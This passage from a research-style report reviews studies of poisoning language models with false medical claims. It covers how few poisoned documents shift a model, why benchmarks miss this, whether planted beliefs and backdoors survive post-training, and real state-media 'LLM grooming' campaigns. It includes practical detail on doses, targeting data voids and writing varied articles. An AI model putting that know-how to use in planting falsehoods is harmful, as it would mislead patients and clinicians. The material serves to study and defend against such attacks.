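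In the spleen experiment by Tian and Rizoiu mentioned earlier, a model trained on false statements that the spleen is on the right side of the body preferred the false answer on all 12 of their questions about the organ's position. Only six of the 14,042 questions in MMLU mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both correctly. Even if it had failed all six, its total score would have fallen by about 0.04 percentage points.

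Ordinary differences between training runs can be much larger than that. In the same study, the researchers trained three pairs of models on true and false statements about a capital city, changing only the random seed between pairs. In two pairs, the poisoned model scored about 0.3 points below the clean one. In the third, it scored 10.4 points above, because the clean model scored unusually low. A developer who compared only that pair might conclude that training on false statements had improved the model.

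The same pattern appears outside medicine. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after fine-tuning on data in which 1% of the examples were poisoned. Across three general benchmarks, the average change was 1.0 percentage point and the largest was 3.4. In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the poisoned model scored slightly higher.

#### Choosing an answer and writing one

The second reason is the form of the questions. In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to rank the right option above a few wrong ones, and the attacker's false claim may not be among them. Examiners choose wrong options to catch the mistakes that students make, so an invented vaccine side effect is unlikely to appear. When the model writes freely, it is not limited to those options and can produce the false claim without being asked about it.

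A model can also write a false answer even when it favours the true one in a direct comparison. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama 3.1 on false capitals for 12 countries and asked for each capital in two ways. The model gave the false city in 6 of 12 replies when asked to name the city, and in 11 of 12 when asked for a sentence. For 10 of these 17 false replies, it scored the true capital higher than the false one when the researchers compared the two names directly. It never gave a true reply while scoring the false capital higher, so in these tests direct comparison missed some falsehoods but raised no false alarms.

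Asking for written answers can still miss errors. A small Qwen model trained on the same false capitals named the wrong city in 11 of 12 replies when asked for the city alone, but described all 12 capitals correctly when asked for a sentence. Asking for a sentence had exposed the error in Llama, so a tester would have to try several forms of each question.

Exam scores are a poor guide to the quality of a model's free-text writing, even when nobody has poisoned the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin et al., 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 42% contained made-up details. The paper also describes a test on more than 2,400 real patient cases. Doctors reached the right diagnosis in 88% to 93% of cases, and the best model scored 16 to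 25 percentage points lower, although language models do well on medical board exams.

The New York team avoided both problems by having clinicians review written passages on the subjects it had poisoned. A hospital could do this for a few subjects, but it doesn't know which ones an attacker has chosen. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on clinical oversight of these systems, reasonably concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main evidence that a model is safe.

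### What the experiment leaves untested

The team inserted its false articles directly into the training data. This was a sensible way to measure how a known amount of false text affects a model, but it did not test the first two premises of the attack, that crawlers collect the planted text and that enough of it survives curation. The experiment therefore can't support the team's claim that an attacker need only "host harmful information online".

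Carew criticises the study for using only one training dataset. The objection is fair, since the same 2,000 false articles could have a different effect in another corpus. A newer corpus made almost entirely from Common Crawl might give them more weight, or it might contain many more true pages about vaccines.

No other team appears to have repeated the whole experiment, with newly pretrained models and blinded clinicians, on a second corpus. The closest independent evidence is the experiment by Graf and colleagues described in the previous section. At the same dose, they measured shifts broadly similar in size to the rise in the vaccine test. This supports the finding that such a small share of poisoned data can have a measurable effect.

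The two measurements are quite different, though, because Graf and colleagues did not have anyone rate free text for harm. Their poison was also far more repetitive, because they used only 40 short handwritten exchanges for each model. For their largest model, 0.001% comes to about 520,000 tokens, so each exchange of about 50 tokens must have appeared roughly 260 times. The New York team used 2,000 articles, which is closer to what a web campaign might look like.

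Later medical papers mostly cite the result without testing it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, uses it as evidence that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical". That goes too far, since the experiment involved no patients and no model in clinical use. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* is more careful and states that all the success rates it reports come from controlled laboratory studies. But it lists one group of attacks under "clinical documentation and diagnosis" although the researchers had used standard language datasets, so a hurried reader could mistake them for tests on clinical systems.

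*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* accepts the New York result but argues that, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions in the material they read are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

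## Whether the false belief lasts and affects decisions

Much of the evidence so far concerns base models, but someone who asks a chatbot about warfarin gets an answer from a model that has also gone through post-training. The attack fails if post-training removes the falsehood, or if the falsehood stays in the model without changing the advice people get. Researchers often say that a model "believes" a false claim when it gives that claim a higher probability than the true alternative. This is shorthand and doesn't imply awareness.

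### The first test of survival through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison models during pretraining and then check what effects remained after post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example replies and then with training on preferences between pairs of replies.

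The team tested four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish in one attack, repeat its private instructions in another, and comply with harmful requests in the third. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger and comes closest to selective poisoning. It promoted one product in each of 50 comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and the wrong answer in each of 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

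All the attacks had a measurable effect after post-training except the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Safety examples may have overwritten that backdoor, since they train the model to refuse such requests. Or the poisoned models may have been too weak to learn it, because they often wrote incoherent text when the trigger appeared.

Belief manipulation survived for both products and facts. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did on questions held out from training. A poisoned 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each state. Many web pages give the true areas, so this case resembles a false drug claim more closely than a backdoor does.

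The 0.1% dose was also apparently split among all 100 comparisons. It totaled 100 million tokens, which leaves about a million for each comparison, or 0.001% of the corpus. The New York University team used the same amount of vaccine misinformation.

However, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as survival, so even a small effect qualified. Their poison documents also imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, which few web pages do. They tried lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which survived at 0.001% of tokens. A false claim that true pages contradict might need a higher dose.

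### How much of a planted preference remains

Graf and colleagues, who made the HalfLife estimates of how planted text reaches a corpus, also measured how much of the text's effect post-training removes. They trained models to favour Pfizer over Moderna, Citroen over Renault, or Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples, but did no preference training afterwards.

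The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models favoured the planted name than clean models of the same size did, before and after post-training. Each figure is an average over the three pairs of rivals, and the doses are shares of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Dose 0.001% | Dose 0.01% | Dose 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
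| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

At the highest dose, post-training cut the largest model's shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. The finished model favoured the planted name in 54.0% of comparisons, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. At the lowest dose, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3.

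The largest model ended up with a shift of about 2 to 3 points at every dose, although the doses differ a hundredfold. A small part of the preference may survive regardless of the dose, but the shift could also be mostly noise, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of rivals.

The poison's format also affected how much of the shift survived post-training. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a chat, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, leaving a question followed by an answer, the 0.1% dose moved the largest base model almost as far, by 18.2 points. After post-training, the shift was −0.3 points, which is effectively zero. In the smallest model, 9.0 of 17.7 points remained. For models above a billion parameters, the version that looks most like an ordinary comment had the least effect after post-training.

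#### Why the larger models kept less

At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. Graf and colleagues report this difference but did not test its cause.

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the same post-training may change them more. All five models also had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually choose smaller steps for larger models, so this post-training may have changed the larger ones more than usual.

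The content of the post-training examples could also matter. Chat data often includes balanced answers to questions about which of two things is better. A model that learns to answer this way well will stop favouring Pfizer over Moderna, but this would not correct a false belief about the dose of acetaminophen. If this explains the result, brand preferences are easier to remove than false medical facts.

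The result could also reflect a change in the test. The researchers questioned each base model in the format of its poisoned training data, and each finished model in the format of its chat training. A larger model might be better at keeping the two formats apart, so the preference could remain in its weights and reappear in another setting.

The larger models' advantage is also less clear at 0.001%, the dose an attacker could most realistically supply. The shifts that remained at that dose were 1.8, 3.1, 4.2, 1.5 and 2.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models lost a greater fraction of their shift, but they had shifted more to begin with. The remaining shift, which is what affects patients, did not decline steadily with model size.

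#### Whether this would hold for frontier models

Applying the table's results to the best commercial models would be little more than guesswork. Those models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and their post-training is longer and includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores.

Other studies disagree on the direction of the trend. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and belief manipulation in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor survived clean post-training more strongly in larger models. Clean examples never contradict a backdoor, as they can a false belief, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that size alone protects a model.

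### Whether further training wears the falsehood away

Models forget, so a falsehood might fade even if no later text contradicts it. Souly and colleagues tested this with their backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Once it worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had spread the poison across training steps. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. They also call earlier findings on whether backdoors survive post-training inconclusive.

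Pretraining itself gives a model little time to forget poison that is scattered at random. If a corpus contains $k$ poison documents, the expected share of training left after the last one is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With 250 poisoned documents, the gap between the last one and the end of pretraining is about 0.4% of the run, or roughly a billion tokens out of 260 billion. Finishing pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text would lengthen the gap. Otherwise, most of the forgetting would have to happen in post-training.

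Further training on clean text about other subjects doesn't always remove a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on false capital cities, then on text that never mentioned those countries. After the second stage, the number of answers beginning with the false city had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165. In similar tests, Llama and Gemma models still wrote the false capital in 11 and 12 of 12 sentences, respectively, after training on fresh, unrelated text.

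This seems to conflict with the fading that Graf and colleagues saw, but the proportion of false text differed greatly. False statements made up between a fifth and a third of the tokens in the main Qwen tests, compared with at most 0.1% in pretraining. Post-training also teaches the model a new way of answering, while training on more web text does not. A hospital that trains a model further on its own notes could therefore leave a planted claim in place unless the notes address it.

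### Evidence from later training at high doses

The most detailed studies of planted beliefs started with a model that already gave the true answer and trained it further on a high concentration of false text, instead of putting that text into pretraining. This takes much less compute than pretraining and produces effects large enough to study closely.

| Study | Stage at which the false text entered | Dose | Clean training afterwards |
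|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens, less for one backdoor | Example replies, then preferences |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.001–0.1% of tokens | Example replies |
| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor | Halfway through pretraining | 0.1–5% of examples | More pretraining |
| Churina and colleagues | After pretraining | 10–100% of statements about 52 facts | None |
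| *Believe It or Not* | After post-training | 40,000 documents per claim, half of all documents | None |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capital cities | After pretraining or post-training | About 35% of tokens in two Qwen models | None in the main test |

In the last three studies, the model is trained on the false text at the end of training, so no later training could make it forget. In a web attack, the model learns from the attacker's text earlier, and the developer trains it further afterward. These studies therefore show what effects a planted belief can have, but not how likely a web attack is to plant one.

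Churina and colleagues tracked how a model's answers changed during training. Answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after long periods with no visible change. A developer who checks a model partway through an update could therefore find nothing wrong shortly before an answer flips.

When asked to justify their false answers early in training, the models gave fluent but false reasons. For example, they supported a wrong atomic number for helium by saying that it has four protons (it has two). Later in training, the models still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into repetition and fragments. The early stage is more dangerous for patients because a confident explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept.

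After training on false English text, the models gave fewer correct answers in both English and Russian, but the effect was weaker in Russian. In English they increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian more of their answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. A planted claim might therefore harm patients unevenly across languages, and checking a model in one language wouldn't show whether its answers in others are affected.

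#### How deeply a planted claim can go

*Believe It or Not* tested 24 false claims, ranging from plausible false news to a wrong law of gravity. For each claim, researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens) that treated the claim as true. The documents included imitation news stories, textbooks and academic papers.

The plausible claims affected much more than direct answers. A model trained to give 450°F instead of 350°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake also used 450°F in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. The medical equivalent would be a model that learns a wrong dose and then writes it into a discharge letter when no one asked about the dose.

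The trained models also held to these claims when challenged. Telling them that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles reduced the false answers only slightly. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the trained models often argued back. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either, though the researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is short by current standards.

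False claims that contradict basic knowledge were less robust. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but flagged it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. This suggests that a subtle error about a drug interaction would last longer than a claim that bleach cures infections.

One of the claims was medical. It falsely said that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval from the US drug regulator. A model trained on this claim sometimes mentioned the drug when not asked about it. For instance, when asked how the regulator assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases, it gave Relyvrio as a leading example. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced these mentions, so poisoned text spread thinly through a web corpus would probably cause fewer of them.

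False answers typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. An attacker could generate that much text cheaply, but in this experiment the documents made up half of a short final round of training. The effect held steady or grew with model size, unlike what Graf and colleagues found. However, the models received no post-training, which might have removed the effect.

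### From false answers to wrong decisions

Most poisoning studies test only a model's answers about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether the false answer also changes decisions that depend on the fact. They trained eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", adding 1,000 for each country. They trained matching copies of the models on true statements.

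The models then took part in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\lvert b_j - w_j(a)\rvert$$

Here $b_j$ is 1 if the model answers yes to question $j$, and $w_j(a)$ is 1 if city $a$ is among the four cities in that question. For any two cities, exactly four of the seven questions include one but not the other. If a model consistently answered as if Berlin were the capital, its answers to all four questions that include only one of Paris and Berlin would favor Berlin, so the result would be Berlin, and a single wrong answer couldn't change that.

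In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the poisoned models favoured the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the poisoned models than for the truthfully trained copies. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it in the game only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the truthfully trained copy.

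The game's tolerance for error explains only part of this. The false fact also had much less influence on the smallest Qwen model when the model had to use it than when it had to state it. The model picked the false capital 94.5% of the time when choosing among all eight names. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

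Poisoning also caused mistakes with no obvious link to the false claim. Accuracy in the game fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Gemma 2 fell the most, from 88.1% to 61.7%, and most of its extra wrong answers named cities other than the planted one. If some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the best fit may be Madrid. A doctor reviewing such errors would see no pattern connecting them to the planted claim.

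Poisoning can also change a model's decisions when a direct check finds no false belief. With half the dose, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so it would have passed a direct check on them. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true city to the false one. The model's preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to nothing in these cases, which a pass-or-fail test can't show.

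#### Why some planted claims spread further than others

The weak effect on decisions seems to contradict *Believe It or Not*, where planted claims carried over into practical tasks. The training text probably explains much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated absurd claims in short statements built from five sentence patterns, while *Believe It or Not* used thousands of different documents with supporting detail and consequences. It found that this variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved a model's use of the claim elsewhere. An attacker who publishes varied articles could therefore do more damage than the guessing game suggests.

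Writing out intermediate steps can also bring a false belief into an answer that a poisoned model would otherwise get right, even though such steps usually make chatbots more accurate. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Qwen model for the currency used in Chile's capital. When it gave only the answer, it correctly named the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro". Across 231 such questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the answer.

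#### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed there had been more than 180 arrests for arson. Police had taken various legal actions against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens in a short round of later training.

Afterwards, the models described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for the planted figure would have missed over half of the false accounts. When the prompt explained the legal categories correctly, none of 12 answers repeated the arrest claim.

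The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still led to the arrest claim in 7 of 12 answers. Similarly, a model's answers could lose a vaccine rumour's count of children supposedly harmed but still attribute the harm to the vaccine.

### Why true statements make the right control

The spleen experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, mentioned earlier for its effect on exam scores, used a control that closely matched the false text.

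One copy of the model trained on 1,800 documents that correctly placed the spleen on the left, and another copy trained on 1,800 that placed it on the right. Both copies also trained on the same 1,200 unrelated documents. The two sets of spleen documents had the same number of tokens and the same distribution of lengths, and each used the words "left" and "right" 1,979 times. Both sets gave the same information about the spleen's function.

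Before this training, the model answered 106 of 135 anatomy questions correctly. Afterward, the copy that learned the false location answered 85 correctly, and the control copy, which learned the true location, answered 84. The loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the misinformation.

The truthful copy, which served as the control, correctly answered all 12 position questions that the poisoned copy got wrong, so those errors can be attributed to the false text. Both copies still answered three questions about the organ's function correctly.

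The same check prevented a worse misreading in another experiment, in which a Llama model trained on false capitals gave unusable replies to 648 of 768 requests for a decision. Its truthfully trained copy gave unusable replies to all 768, so the failures were not evidence of damage from misinformation.

### Correcting the fact

A developer who discovers a planted claim might train the model on the true version. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on Qwen models whose earlier training had replaced the true capitals with false ones. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the guessing game they chose it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction chose it on 88.4%.

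Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. The corrected models did decide badly, but mostly because of the correction itself, since the poisoned models had still chosen correctly on 81% to 94% of boards before it.

The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false belief wasn't guiding their choices either. They answered "true" to about half of the yes-or-no questions, whether or not that was right, so they had largely lost the ability to play the game. It is unclear why the same correction didn't harm clean models. The experiment covered only one small model and three training runs, and similar tests on other models were inconclusive because their clean copies also deteriorated.

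In a second version, the researchers added the false statements without removing the true ones. Correction again restored nearly all the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Several of the clean copies also did poorly after the extra training, so this loss may have little to do with the poison. A real attack would leave the true pages in place, so this version is a better guide to how well correction would work after one.

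## What makes medical topics a realistic target

A model learns a false drug dose by the same process as a false capital city, so poisoning works the same way on medicine as on any other topic. If the sixth premise is correct and medicine is especially exposed, the reason must be what people have written about it, who gains from changing that text, and what happens to a patient who believes a wrong answer.

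### Facts that few pages state

Thousands of drugs are on sale, each with its own doses, side effects and list of people who shouldn't take it. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured how much of this information appears in ordinary reference text. For each of 574 drugs, the study took from a medical database three conditions the drug treats and three that make the drug dangerous, then searched for them in the drug's Wikipedia article and in up to 40 PubMed abstracts.

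The two sources together mentioned 29.0% of the uses but only 15.9% of the dangers. Both figures are probably too low, because the database often lists a narrow form of a disease where the text gives only the general name. Official US drug labels have the same problem, yet they mentioned uses and dangers at about the same rate (23.7% and 22.9%).

Small open models had a similar gap. Qwen2.5 models were asked to pick the right condition from five options, so guessing would score 20%. As the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on which condition a drug treats, but none scored above 27.2% on which condition makes a drug dangerous. If an attacker falsely wrote that one of these drugs is safe for people with a certain disease, the model would often not have learned otherwise.

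When a model knows little about a drug, it may rely on the drug's name. Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of 653 drug names with invented syllables to find out which part a model relied on. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the full name mattered most for 115 drugs and the ending for 120. For another 384, the model's answers didn't reliably differ between the real name and an invented one. The ending tended to matter more for names that were rarer in the training corpus, but the correlation was weak (−0.21).

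A model's ability to guess a drug's properties from its name can help or hinder an attacker. A false claim that an obscure penicillin is suitable for people allergic to penicillin contradicts what the model has learned about the whole class. The model is more likely to learn a false claim about something particular to that drug, such as its dose.

Larger models give an attacker fewer poorly learned medical facts to target. In the test by Jia and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly interpreted 96% of the hospital shorthand, compared with 54% for the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo. It also correctly interpreted terms that barely appear in open corpora, so a commercial model can have learned a fact that is rare on the open web. Rayeed and colleagues did not test drug interactions or any model above 14 billion parameters.

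Developers can also favour trusted sources, as The Pile does by including PubMed, but PubMed abstracts cover drugs' uses better than their dangers. Rayeed and colleagues devoted half of their PubMed searches to adverse effects and reasons not to give a drug, yet the abstracts named only 11.4% of the dangers, compared with 26.3% of the uses. Papers on a drug's toxicity rarely list the conditions in which the drug should not be given.

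Some of the better health sites are opting out of AI crawling. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from an open corpus every site that had opted out by January 2025. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. Health sites were among the 20 domains that lost the most documents, and the share of personal blogs rose. The effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model was small. Restoring the medical sites late in a long training run raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%. In a shorter run, restoring them made no clear difference to the score.

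### Falsehoods already in the corpora

The attacker has the opposite problem on a popular subject, because thousands of people have already argued both sides. Jia and colleagues counted such arguments for 12 disputed claims in the open corpora Dolma, C4 and RedPajama.

For each claim, they searched for documents containing both of its key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism". Two words can share a page by coincidence, so they selected up to 100 documents in which the terms came within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then sorted these into $n_s$ documents that supported the claim, $n_a$ that opposed it and $n_u$ that were unclear. From these counts they calculated

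$$R=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_a},\qquad N_s=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_a+n_u}\times\rho\times N$$

where $R$ is the supporting share of the documents that take a side, and $N_s$ is the estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus. $N$ is the number of documents containing both terms, and $\rho$ is the fraction of those in which the terms are close together.

The table gives their results for six of the claims in Dolma. The last column, calculated from those results, shows what the supporting share would become if an attacker added 250 documents to the corpus.

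| Claim | Supporting documents | Supporting share | Share with 250 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 31% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 62% |
| Chelation, which removes metals from the blood, treats autism | 990 | 23% | 27% |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 390 | 29% | 40% |
| Magnets treat arthritis | 330 | 66% | 77% |
| MMS, a bleach sold as a remedy, treats autism | 120 | 6% | 16% |

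An attacker would need about 56,000 more documents to raise the vaccine claim's share to half, but 250 would noticeably shift the shares of the last three claims. These figures are rough because at most 100 documents were sorted for each claim, which gives a share of 31% a margin of error of at least nine points.

The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very few from peer-reviewed research. Even on the sound claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side disagreed, mostly citing personal anecdotes.

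#### How the models' answers followed the corpora

General models supported these claims more often when the question assumed they were true. When asked whether there was any evidence that chelation treats cancer, all four correctly answered that no reliable data support it. When asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan T5 answered only that doctors use it for that purpose, and two others hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

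The claims about fluoride and magnets had the highest supporting shares, and none of the three models with known training corpora denied either of them. Across all 12 claims, the link between supporting share and the models' answers was much weaker. Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support, and compared the totals with the corpus figures. The correlation was 0.28 with the supporting share and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With so few claims, either correlation could easily be due to chance. Their signs do fit the earlier argument that a falsehood's share of the documents on its subject matters more than the number of documents supporting it.

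The models were also fairly weak. Nan (2026) cautions in a review of the field, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, that findings from earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones.

#### Why planted documents are hard to pick out

If someone added 250 articles to Dolma claiming that vaccines cause autism, a reviewer who picked a random document supporting that claim would get one of the 250 about once in 185 tries. The reviewer probably wouldn't recognise it, because a sincere blogger and a paid one can write the same sentence. Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, point out that honest error and deliberate deception are difficult to tell apart without knowing the author's intent.

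Repetition is also weak evidence of poisoning. Many of the documents that Jia and colleagues could not classify were low-quality pages that largely duplicated one another, so batches of similar articles are normal in a web corpus.

A developer who only wants an accurate model doesn't need to know who planted a false document, or whether anyone did, since removing it helps either way. Intent does matter to anyone trying to establish whether an attack has happened.

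Poisoned articles are hardest to notice on subjects that already have extensive coverage, but they also have the least effect there. Fifty new articles about an obscure drug could change what a model learns. They would be conspicuous to anyone who looked, because hardly anything else mentions the drug, but nobody routinely looks.

### False claims in the form of a study

Reliable medical claims usually come with a sample size, a P value and a list of references, and language models can easily imitate this format. Sun and colleagues cite a test in which a model produced 102 misleading blog posts with invented references in 65 minutes. Nan adds that many false health claims are partly true or lack context, which makes them hard for automated checks to catch. As noted earlier, models also tend to favour formal text.

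An attacker can publish such a study on his own site, but a preprint server or a careless journal would give it more authority. The bixonimania papers got onto a preprint server, and a journal article then cited one of them. This single case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Preprint servers screen submissions, and journals retract papers. But retraction often comes too late to keep a paper out of a language model's training data, because earlier web snapshots and copies on other sites still contain it. Fan and colleagues found that copies remained in their corpus after they removed the blocked sites, including the medical news site Medical Xpress. The share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared on Medical Xpress fell only from 0.70% to 0.64%, because so much of the same text was on other sites.

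Giving trusted sources more weight is a better defence against most of today's medical misinformation, which comes from shops, blogs and news sites. It would backfire with a fake that had reached a journal, because the developer would give the fake extra weight too.

### Who would want to do it

Sellers of remedies have a financial motive, and commercial health sites already carry many of the disputed claims in Dolma. Sellers presumably wrote those pages to win customers, but crawlers collected them anyway. A seller who wanted to influence models deliberately would probably target live retrieval, which works much sooner than training. Marketers call the work of getting a brand into AI answers generative engine optimisation (GEO), and *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers found malicious versions of it effective.

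Opponents of vaccination want to persuade people and may not care about money. A newly approved vaccine would be a much easier target for them than childhood vaccines, because far less has been written about it.

Governments have the resources to publish on a scale that no shop or campaigner could match, and the best-documented campaigns are theirs.

Another group wants to damage the models themselves. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who aim to make chatbots useless. That isn't selective poisoning, but a dangerous medical answer would embarrass a developer more than naming the wrong capital city would.

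### Campaigns aimed at language models

The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a practice now called "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

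Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a far lower figure. They put 13 questions based on the network's claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

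Nearly all of the citations came in reply to very specific questions, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in reply to all kinds of questions.

That argument is less convincing for selective poisoning. An attacker who knows about data voids would choose one, or create one by inventing a detail that no newspaper has covered, and the effects would then appear only on narrow questions. So the pattern doesn't show whether anyone intended it. But the audit is evidence against the larger fear that the network has changed what chatbots say about well-covered events.

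The audit also can't show whether an answer came from training data or live retrieval, because all four chatbots could search the web. A cited page is a sign of live retrieval, but an answer with no citation could have come from either.

#### State media in training data

The best evidence for an effect through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that matched articles coordinated by the Chinese state. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of the documents that mention political leaders or institutions. After they trained Llama 2 further on as few as 6,400 such articles, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

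China is one of many countries whose media appear in these corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from the FineWeb collections.

State media therefore reach training corpora in bulk, and training on them can change a model's answers. But the 6,400 documents were concentrated in an extra round of training rather than scattered through pretraining. The evidence on commercial models is indirect. They can complete some distinctive state-media phrases, and they answer more favourably in Chinese than in English. Chinese newspapers also aim to persuade human readers, so their presence in a corpus doesn't prove that anyone meant to influence a model. Making a model generally favour a government is also different from making it give a wrong dose.

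Some developers already try to reduce the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data, which the model's developers believe nobody had done before.

#### The rabies hoax

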